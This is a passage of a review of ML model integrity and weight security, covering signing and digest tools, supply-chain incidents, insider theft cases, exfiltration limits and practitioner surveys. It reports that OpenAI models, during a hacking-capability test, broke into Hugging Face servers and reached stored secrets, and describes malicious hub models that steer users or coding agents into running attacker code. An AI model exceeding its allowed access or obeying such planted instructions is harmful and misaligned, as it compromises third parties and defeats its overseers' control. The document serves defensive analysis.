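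Pickle files remain in heavy use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models, from 500 million to 2.1 billion, over the two years to March 2025. Part of this rise must come from the growth of Hugging Face itself, because *PickleBall* (2025) counted 2,296 popular repositories at the start of its two-year study and 16,661 at the end. Hugging Face offers to convert old models to safetensors automatically, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that the models' owners had not accepted 83.5% of the proposed conversions.

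### A hidden rule in the scoring code

Suppose an insider adds the rule from Hall's O'Reilly article, which approves any applicant aged 0 with 99 years at the same address, and an accomplice uses it to get a loan. An auditor later questions the loan and finds the following record. (The digests are invented and shortened.)

| Item | Recorded with the decision | Approved for release 31 |
|---|---|---|
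| Weights | 7be1… | 7be1… |
| Feature pipeline | 52d0… | 52d0… |
| Configuration | e6f3… | e6f3… |
| Scoring code | a94c… | 3f20… |
| Approver | – | Head of credit risk, 10 February |

The first column comes from the audit log, which also holds the applicant's inputs, the time and the release number. The second comes from the registry. The weights match but the scoring code does not, so the program that approved the loan was not the one the head of credit risk had signed off on. The auditor can compare the two programs line by line, find the extra rule, and run the application through the signed-off version to see what the decision should have been. The server's access records may show who made the change.

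The log must contain a digest of the code that the server actually loaded, computed by software that the insider cannot edit. If the log only copied "release 31" from a settings file, the record would look normal even if the insider had changed the code.

The bank could have stopped the change much earlier by checking the code each time the scoring service starts. If the insider edits only the program, its digest will not match the manifest. If the insider also edits the manifest, its signature will no longer be valid. In both cases the service should not start.

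An insider who can sign releases can get past both checks. They add the rule, compute a new digest and sign a new manifest, and the signature is valid because they used the real key. The bank can make this harder by requiring a second person's signature, or by giving the key to a build service that signs only code a colleague has reviewed. A transparency log would record when the insider signed, which could expose the fraud or help prove it later.

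The rule might also get through review, perhaps hidden in a long change. Every digest, signature and approval would then be valid. Replaying old applications would not reveal the rule, because no earlier applicant was aged 0. A check for impossible values would also miss it if the insider chose a rare but possible trigger, such as a loan of exactly $17,431 for a customer with two middle names. The trusted benchmark model that Hall suggests could catch that if the accomplice would clearly have been refused without the rule.

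A signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the file behaves well. A reviewer can at least read the rules in scoring code, whereas a rule that someone trained into a neural network's weights doesn't appear in any line of code.

### Modelstamp's tests of what a check can catch

In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) tested these limits with a small Python tool. When a developer saves a model, the tool writes a manifest with the file's digest and the versions of relevant software libraries. It checks both before loading the model. The developer can also protect the manifest with a shared HMAC key.

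| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the model but not the manifest | Rejected |
| Change the digest in the manifest but not the model | Rejected |
| Replace a protected model and manifest with unprotected ones | Rejected |
| Protect the replacement with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Replace a model and its unprotected manifest together | Accepted |
| Edit the model's description in an unprotected manifest | Accepted |
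| Protect the replacement with the real shared key | Accepted |
| Put back an older model with its own valid manifest | Accepted |

Dhekne predicted all eight results. The last is a rollback attack, which also works against digital signatures. An insider who cannot sign anything could restore an old release with a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the check must require a particular version as well as a valid signature.

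The other main test covered 14 changes to the software around a model. A different library version can alter a model's behaviour even when the model file is identical. The tool reported each relevant change, such as a new version of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and ignored irrelevant ones, even when six unrelated packages changed at once. Again, all results were as expected. Dhekne chose the cases to confirm that the tool follows its rules, so they do not show how often it would catch problems in practice. The tool tracks nine packages, but not PyTorch, which many neural networks depend on. By default, it warns about a changed library but still loads the model.

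Checking a file took 0.032 seconds for 10 mebibytes and 3.3 seconds for one gibibyte, or about 307 mebibytes a second. At that speed, checking a credit scorecard would take almost no time, but a 140-gigabyte language model would take a little over seven minutes.

### Faster hashing for large models

A standard hash function processes a file in order because each step needs the previous step's result. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) divided the model into 8,192-byte blocks, hashed them in parallel on a graphics processor and combined the digests in a Merkle tree. The model has to enter the graphics processor's memory to run anyway, so a check there can detect earlier tampering on disk or in transit.

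The tests covered five models with between 60 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as signing software running on an ordinary processor. The highest figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage because it comes from SHA-3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, which many processors have special circuits for, the greatest speedup on the same graphics card was about 30 times. Signing the finished digest took nine milliseconds.

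Data sets need a different method because training programs shuffle them, and shuffling changes an ordinary digest. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, gives each item its own digest and adds these together, so the total is the same in any order. This also lets one training run use data from several suppliers and check a separate signature from each. With small batches of images, authentication on an ordinary processor took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare data, compared with 13% using Sentry. For text, the share fell from 76% to 5%.

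The largest model in these tests, GPT2-XL, is tiny by current standards. The method also assumes that signers are honest and that their keys are safe, so it would not stop Hall's insider from signing the altered code.

### Start-up time in a serving system

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the overhead of checks when an operator starts a model on a server. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines, and KServe, a platform for serving models on it, starts more copies of a model when demand rises. Often, each new copy downloads the weights from a storage service and uses them without checking them. An attacker who has taken over the storage can then substitute other weights undetected.

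Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, timed downloads of 2, 14 and 140 gigabyte files, about the size of models with one, seven and 70 billion parameters. Each file contained a small working model padded with random data. The median download of the largest file took 37 minutes. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash data faster than the disk could store it. Computing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the entire file from disk again.

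The study also compared ways to deliver the model. An operator can package it as a container image, the format Kubernetes already uses for programs. Kubernetes identifies images by their digests, can check them before running them, and keeps a copy on the machine.

| Delivery of the 140 GB file | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
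| Download from storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The image takes about twice as long as the download on the first start, because the machine writes the data once and then unpacks it, but it saves time overall by the second start. For this operator, the image would therefore be faster as well as more secure. It also permanently occupies about 140 gigabytes of disk, while the download needs that much for each running copy.

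The tests ran on one machine with a local storage service, so a busy network could change the times. They measured hashing but not the checking of signatures, which KServe's developers were still reviewing as a proposal. In that design, a failed check stops the model from starting, and so does a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. The same attacker can therefore keep new copies from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The check also runs only once, so another program that shares the model's storage could still change the files after they pass.

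### How many publishers sign

Few publishers signed their models when researchers last counted. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) had any signed changes. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, also checked whether signatures were valid. On Hugging Face, 20.2% were valid, compared with 50.2% on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, and 68.5% on Maven, which serves Java. All signatures were valid on Docker Hub, which had a dedicated signing tool. Hugging Face signatures also covered individual changes instead of the finished model, so a model could include both signed and unsigned changes.

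These counts predate OpenSSF's format, so they do not show how many publishers have adopted it. They are probably most useful for showing what leads publishers to sign. Nearly everyone signed on Maven, where it was compulsory, and signing declined on PyPI after the site stopped encouraging it. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no increase in signing after well-publicised attacks or new standards. Requiring signatures for popular models on Hugging Face could therefore increase signing more than further warnings are likely to.

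Users also have to check the signatures. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six language models that install software for researchers. They opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified it in none, even when it was forged. The study concludes that the software around the model should run the check before any installation. This seems sensible, since the check would then run regardless of what the model does.

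### The costs of keys and storage

Key management is the hardest part to automate. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that signing can fail when a signer uses the wrong key, lets a key expire, signs the wrong file or forgets to publish the public key. A stolen key causes more trouble. If the bank revokes it, every model signed with it may fail its check, and a system that refuses unsigned models could not start any of them. If a log reliably records when each model was signed, the bank can keep accepting signatures made before the theft. Keyless signing avoids the need to store keys, but checking its signatures can require access to Sigstore's public services, which an isolated bank network may not allow. Such a bank can run a private version of those services or use its own certificates.

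Signatures need little space. Gan and Ghodsi stored a separate digest for each of the 932 layers of one image model, which added only 0.11% to its size. Keeping old versions takes far more space. Fifty versions of a 140-gigabyte model occupy seven terabytes, though 50 scorecards fit on any laptop. For a bank, the training data are likely to be the larger burden, and a snapshot preserves personal details that the bank might otherwise delete. The bank can delete the snapshot and keep the digest, but the digest can only be used to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, not to recover the data.

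The work also grows each time an operator changes a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation needs a new digest and signature, so a model that a company fine-tunes, quantizes and converts to another format needs three of each. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes matching the controls to the harm an artifact could do. A named but changeable version may be enough for a laptop experiment, while a model that affects live decisions would need a fixed digest, a signature that the system enforces, a controlled route into the company and a quick way to withdraw it. Brandes has not tested the scheme on real institutions, but it would let a bank concentrate on its scoring service rather than its analysts' prototypes.

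## Cases of stolen and altered models

Signatures and digests protect a model from unauthorized changes, but many incidents involve people who were authorized to open or publish the files, such as employees, contractors and account owners. The cases below date from 2022 to 2026, and the problems went unnoticed for between a few days and 19 months.

### Malicious models on a public hub

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones. Two came from the account Mir2k and contained a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. On 26 November 2026, the account's owner changed the template that wraps each prompt so that the models produced text urging users to start the program. The other three models, from a second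 account, were designed to make coding agents run an attacker's script.

Reports disagree on whether the models appeared on 14 or 22 November, so they were online for between five and 13 days before Düzgün exposed them. By then they had been downloaded 2,428 times. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a Hong Kong news article, reports a total of 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the last of the models on 29 November, which means 379 came after the discovery. The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because a download infects nobody until a person or an agent runs the attacker's command.

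A signature would only have confirmed that the files came from Mir2k, so it would not have helped. A version record would have been more useful. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the trigger. A user who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the trigger, and a user who kept file digests can tell which copy they have.

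On 24 November, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face with files that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that same day, and that JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

### A model name with a new owner

Many programs request a model by its owner's name and the model's name. If the owner deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the owner's name and upload a different model under it. *Model Namespace Reuse*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this could give an attacker control of programs that still used the old name.

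The same thing can happen after a model moves to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, but SC Media reports that the redirect stops if someone re-registers the old name. The researchers found abandoned models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that companies use to run models. They registered some of the names and got their own code to run on both services.

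This was a demonstration, so it had no victims. The missing control was a record of the exact model version. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* relays advice to request a specific commit (a saved version of the files) and keep a copy in trusted storage. A new owner's model would have a different commit, so the request would fail instead of fetching the wrong model.

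### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who got into the hub itself could alter models from honest publishers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an intruder entered part of the company's production systems and reached some internal data sets and several credentials. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had broken in during a test of their hacking abilities. The models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

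The intrusion seems to have lasted only days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* mentions more than 17,000 logged events over a weekend. It quotes Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, who credits the detection to monitoring for unusual behaviour on the servers rather than to defences at the edge of the network.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or data sets, and its checks on its published software found no problems. A hub can say this with confidence only if it has records of the original files stored where the intruder could not reach them. Users who had kept their own digests of the files could check for themselves.

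### United States v. Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The charges did not involve model weights. While still at Google, Ding accepted a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

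Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, 19 months after they began. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Google noticed at the start of that month that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted Google's files, and closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

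The logs had recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody had examined them in a way that revealed the pattern. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, which would be about two billion over the 346 days. Prosecutors counted just over 1,200 documents. If each document was one event, Ding's uploads made up about one event in 1.7 million. Grouping the events by employee would have made his uploads much easier to see, because he uploaded 129 documents on the first day alone.

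A check on employees' locations also failed. The indictment says that Google compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where they logged in, and raised an alert if the locations differed. Ding asked an intern to swipe his badge for him while he was in China. Google should have been able to see the mismatch but did not flag it. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another.

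In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

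The trial did not establish how much harm Ding did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes a much quicker discovery. The company alleges that Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. Li resigned on 28 July and left on 1 August, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On 11 August, 17 days after the copying, xAI found it during a routine review of logs from software that looks for data leaving the company. xAI says that Li admitted taking the files, in writing and with his lawyer present.

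The log review found the transfer, but ten days too late to stop Li from leaving with the files. If xAI had checked his recent transfers when he resigned, it could have questioned him while he was still an employee. The software recorded the transfer but did not block it.

Recovering the files was harder than discovering the loss. According to the complaint, Li changed the password of the most important account on the day xAI demanded the files, and later said he could not remember it. In September, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. The order was temporary and did not decide whether xAI's claims were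 true.

xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. In June 2026, the judge dismissed that suit for the second time, without allowing xAI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that a company does not encourage theft by asking a new recruit about past work. Logs can show what an employee copied, but they are unlikely to show what a rival knew about it.

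### Outsiders with access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of testers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered good enough at hacking to be dangerous. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of a private online forum began using the model the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed where to find the model using information leaked from another company.

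The group kept its access until at least 21 April, when Bloomberg published the story. By then the access had lasted less than three weeks, and a journalist's source seems to have revealed it before anyone found it in the logs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

None of these reports says that the group obtained the weights. The group could use the model but not copy the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. The weak point was access through a contractor. A list of approved testers is of little use if the system accepts anyone who connects through a contractor, so the operator needs to tie each session to a named person and raise an alert for anyone not on the list.

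### What trade-secret law requires

Treating models as commercial assets, as Hall advises, can also affect their legal protection. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. This definition applies to both private lawsuits such as xAI's and prosecutions such as Ding's. xAI lists model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts among its trade secrets. A company that left its weights where anyone could copy them might be unable to claim trade secret protection for them.

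To show that Google's measures were reasonable, the indictment lists guards, badges, two-step logins, file-transfer logs, restricted access to sensitive documents, and agreements that every employee signed. Ding's lawyers disputed this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some documents had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand Google's labels.

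The jury convicted Ding anyway, so measures can be reasonable even if they fail for 19 months. In some cases the standard may be lower still. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes a dispute over satellite equipment in which a company had shown photographs to investors without asking them to sign confidentiality agreements. The court accepted that an implicit understanding of confidentiality might be enough. An AI developer would be unwise to depend on this, since it would have to convince a court that everyone understood the information was confidential.

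Inventories and logs are evidence in such cases. The jurors in Ding's trial had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, a task that is much easier if the owner already has a list of what is secret and why. Access logs can show who copied a file and when, and approval records can show that few people could copy it. The defence can use the same records, for example if they show that 160,000 people had access.

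### Controls on stored weights

In 2024, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which became a common reference on the subject. They described 38 ways to steal a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Their recommendations included keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

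Protecting a model's weights starts with an inventory of every copy, because a thief needs only the least protected one. Besides the copy in the registry, the same weights may be on training machines, on servers in several data centres, in backups and with an outside evaluator. The inventory should record each copy's location, digest, purpose, owner and deletion date. Morin advises companies to back up weights as carefully as databases, because an intruder could destroy the weights as well as steal them, but each backup is another copy to guard.

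Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. A researcher who wants to test a model's answers can send it prompts without being able to copy its weights. If each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or having their login stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, with 500 such people and about 2% with 20.

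Programs need the same restrictions. International Business Times reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Secrets here are usually passwords or keys, and a single one can open an otherwise well-protected system.

Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone copies the weights. With 20 people there are 190 possible pairs, and if each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that some pair could steal the weights together is about 0.02%. This estimate is too optimistic because the second person may approve requests out of habit or as a favour, like the colleagues at Google who swiped each other's badges. The rule also doesn't cover servers that load the weights automatically, so the operator has to check what code those servers run.

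Some developers have adopted these controls. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. In 2026, Ding's trial showed that Google keeps extensive logs but that people read little of them, and the Mythos case showed that a contractor's systems can be easier to enter than the developer's own.

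### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. If S is the size of the file and L is the amount of data allowed out each day, copying the file takes at least

t = S / L

days. A file of 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, takes 100 days at 10 gigabytes a day. Without a limit, a connection of one gigabit per second could carry it in a little over two hours.

| What the thief wants | No limit (one gigabit per second) | 100 GB a day | 10 GB a day |
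|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 100 days |
| Model of 140 GB | 19 minutes | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| 14,000 pages of documents (about 1.4 GB) | 11 seconds | Less than a day | Less than a day |

The last row estimates the size of the pages Ding took, assuming 100 kilobytes each. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him. Such a limit protects large weights, but not designs, source code or a bank's scorecard.

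The limit only delays a thief, so its value depends on how soon someone notices the theft. xAI took 17 days to find Li's alleged copying. In that time, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day could take 17% of a 1-terabyte model, which would probably be of little use alone. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's uploads, long enough for the same thief to take the whole model almost six times.

The operator has to apply the limit to all the machines together. If each of 50 servers had its own daily limit of 10 gigabytes, an attacker who controlled them all could steal the file in two days. The operator should also base the calculation on the smallest version worth stealing. A quantized copy with four bits per weight instead of 16 would cut the 100 days to 25.

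A deployed model also has to send answers to its users. One million answers a day, at 1,000 tokens each and about four bytes a token, come to 4 gigabytes, which is within the limit. At 100 million answers a day, a service sends out 400 gigabytes, enough to transfer the whole model in two and a half days. A service that size therefore needs a separate route for answers, with checks that nothing else leaves through it.

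### When to review access logs

Nobody can read six million events a day, so the company has to choose which ones to review. Departures are an obvious choice, since both Ding and Li copied files while they were arranging to work elsewhere. A company with 160,000 employees, 10% of whom leave each year, would have about 44 departures a day to review. Google's six million daily events, spread evenly over the same number of employees, come to about 38 per person per day, or 14,000 a year, which a program can sort in seconds.

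A review at departure should also cover older uploads. Google's investigator looked at Ding's latest uploads in December 2023 and missed the larger set from the year before. Detecting an employee who plans to stay, or who copies files long before resigning, would require other triggers, such as a first transfer to a personal account or an unusual number of files in one day. Many of these alarms would be false, so the company should respond by talking to the employee rather than accusing them.

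### The cost to research

Researchers object that strict controls slow their work. They often have to access the weights to study or retrain a model, and a cautious company may make them request approval each time. If 200 researchers each need two approvals a day and wait 15 minutes for each, together they lose 100 hours a day. Restricting documents also makes it harder for engineers to learn from one another's work, which is probably why Google let so many employees read its chip designs.

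A company can avoid much of this delay by controlling copying more strictly than use. Researchers could run any experiment inside a secure environment without asking, and would need approval only to take large files out. Charts and test results are small enough to fit within a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. This arrangement suits researchers who work on the company's own machines, but it is less convenient for outside evaluators and for teams that use several cloud providers.

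These burdens are easier to justify for a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. Theft of a bank's scorecard might show fraudsters which answers earn points. That risk justifies restricting access, but it hardly justifies delaying every analyst.

### Openly released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they are no longer secret, so limits on outgoing data and trade-secret claims no longer apply to them. The developer may still have other secrets, such as its training data or an unreleased model. Anyone can study or adapt the published weights, and nobody can steal them because everyone already has permission to copy them.

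The integrity of a published model still matters, and may matter more, because one altered file can reach thousands of users whom the developer does not know. The developer should restrict who can publish under its name and post each release's digest somewhere other than the model hub.

Users have to check the same copy of a model that they load. Infosecurity Magazine describes flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month, that let a model's files run code despite a safeguard. The library checked the files and loaded the code at different times, so the code it loaded could differ from what it had checked. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026, six weeks after the security company Zafran reported the first two, but users who had not installed the new version were still exposed.

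A hub can delete a malicious model but not the copies people have already made. Up to 2,807 copies of the five models from November may still be on people's computers, and those people may not know about the scan. A published list of the malicious files' digests would let security software find the copies.

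## Surveys of practice and official guidance

Unlike Google, xAI and Anthropic, most organisations that use machine learning do not have large security teams. Researchers learn about these organisations mainly through interviews and questionnaires.

### The 2020 interviews

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models from attack. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 28 organisations, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, ten were in cybersecurity and two were banks.

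All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said no, three said yes, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction gives the share answering no as 25 of 28 instead of 22 of 25, which looks like a mistake.) One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

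Each organisation also named the attack that would harm it most. Ten named data poisoning and six named model theft. Only two named crafted inputs, the attack that Blacklight and the 2019 stateful detector were built to catch. None named attacks through suppliers or software dependencies, the route by which the malicious models on Hugging Face reached people. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

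The interviewers worked for Microsoft and picked organisations with fairly mature machine learning, mostly in fields such as security, health care and government. The sample included no start-ups. This selection probably made protection look more common than it was.

### What practitioners monitor now

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages, and paid another 28 to take part through the recruitment site Prolific. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer.

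Of these respondents, 77% monitored machine-learning systems in production. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners found that most deployed models went unmonitored. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors only one model out of ten still counts towards the 77%.

Poor model performance made up 38% of the problems respondents described, slow responses 25%, security and privacy violations 11%, and unfairness 8%. The low figure for security is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since respondents could report only the attacks they noticed. Respondents did think security mattered. When they picked the aspects of a system they most wanted to monitor, they chose security and fairness equally often, each about two-thirds as often as model performance.

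Their tools were less balanced than their priorities. They had purpose-built software for drift, which runs statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a model's inputs. The security tools they named were mostly general products, such as web firewalls, vulnerability scanners and systems that collect security logs. A web firewall can block a flood of requests from one address, but it does not normally check whether a customer's queries are slightly altered copies of one another.

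One respondent wrote in "model version and updates" as something to monitor. The questionnaire did not list that option, so this one answer is weak evidence of how many people track versions.

Respondents also estimated how long they took to find and fix a problem, with 44% saying one or two days and 39% saying three days or more. At that pace, many would still have been investigating when the two-day main burst of OpenAI's July distillation case ended.

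In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) used group discussions instead of a questionnaire. They held seven sessions with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described real incidents and how they had noticed them and found the cause.

Leest and colleagues used the discussions to catalogue everything the teams recorded. Statistics on the model's predictions came up in six sessions, statistics on its inputs in five, and statistics on the resulting actions, such as how often the system intervened, in four. The catalogue has no entry for attacks. The researchers' questions were neutral and did not steer anyone away from the subject, but they spoke to data scientists, engineers and business staff, and a bank's security team might have answered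 differently. Even so, if only the security team watches for attackers, the people who understand the model may never see evidence of an attack.

In four sessions, teams tracked their figures separately for different groups, which is also the first step in testing for disparate impact. The groups were mostly commercial, such as countries, devices and types of customer, and the teams used them to explain shifts in the data.

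The teams recorded versions but did not connect these records to their alerts. One participant said of the version history that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden change in the data. That participant's team had once spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in its incoming data. An unauthorised change would presumably take them at least as long to find. Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every response with its component versions, which would help teams find both kinds of change.

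Other recent evidence is thinner. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. People with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models (p = 0.017 and 0.035), while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The security result is only suggestive, because the study ran six such tests and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008.

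### Inventories and incident response

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveys businesses about their security every year. It carried out the fieldwork for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary on a business advice site for Northern Ireland, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures for its risks.

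The 24% is hard to interpret because it is a share of a group that includes companies only considering AI, which have nothing to protect yet. It also can't be used to tell whether practice has improved since 2020, because the earlier figure is too imprecise. Three of the 25 organisations that answered Kumar and colleagues' question (12%) said they secured their systems. Even if those 25 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Many businesses also lack basic controls. DSIT found that 30% monitored their users' activity, which produces the kind of record that xAI used to find its missing files.

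*AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff. Only 12% said that their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident. Many respondents were auditors and privacy staff, who might not know even if their engineers did. But an attacker can keep working while staff look for someone who does know.

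In 2020, Kumar and colleagues called for playbooks, written instructions that tell a security team what to do when someone attacks a model. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still calls for them and describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It also calls for tools that can detect tampering with a model and return the system to a version known to be safe. A team could restore that version only if it had kept a copy and could prove that nobody had altered it.

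A survey can establish that a company has a control, but not that the control works. Google could truthfully have reported that it had file-transfer logs and badge checks, yet neither stopped Linwei Ding. Someone has to test the control, for example by copying a harmless file out of the company and timing how long the security team takes to notice.

### Surveys by companies that sell security

Companies that sell security products and advice also publish surveys. They have a commercial reason to find that customers are badly prepared, and they often say little about how they chose their respondents.

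DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, surveyed 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in May 2026. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* reports that 75% of their organisations had deployed four or more AI systems in the previous six months. Almost half had no central view of their AI systems and what those systems were doing.

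IANS Research, a firm that advises security executives, found in *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) that 60% of organisations kept a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audited their AI inventory. If everyone who audits also keeps a register, about six in ten registers go unaudited, and an unaudited list soon omits new tools and retains old ones. Only 21% had an inventory of the accounts and keys that programs use, although a stolen key can give an attacker the same access to a model as a paying customer.

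The pattern is plausible, because making a list takes less work than maintaining one. However, a register of approved tools is much less detailed than the model registry a bank would need to catch a change to its scoring code. For example, an entry that reads "credit model, approved" would not reveal that an insider had replaced the file.

### How NIST's workshops divided monitoring

Rao and colleagues combined workshops with a literature review for NIST's report on monitoring. In April and May 2025, they held one workshop for 33 federal experts, another for 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 participants. These add up to 216, but the appendix gives a total of more than 250. The literature review grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into categories, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

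They ended up with six categories.

| Category | What the operator wants to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent |
| Human factors | How people use the system, and whether its output is clear and good |
| Security | Whether the system can withstand attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies |
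| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people more widely |

Hall wanted one monitoring programme to cover drift, attacks and unequal outcomes. This scheme mostly puts them under three separate headings. For instance, a participant's question about how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others appears under large-scale impacts. The categories help organise research, but a company that gave each one to a different team could miss a case that belongs to several. If an insider changed a bank's code to reject one group, the fairness team might blame the economy for the group's falling approvals, while the security team saw no intrusion.

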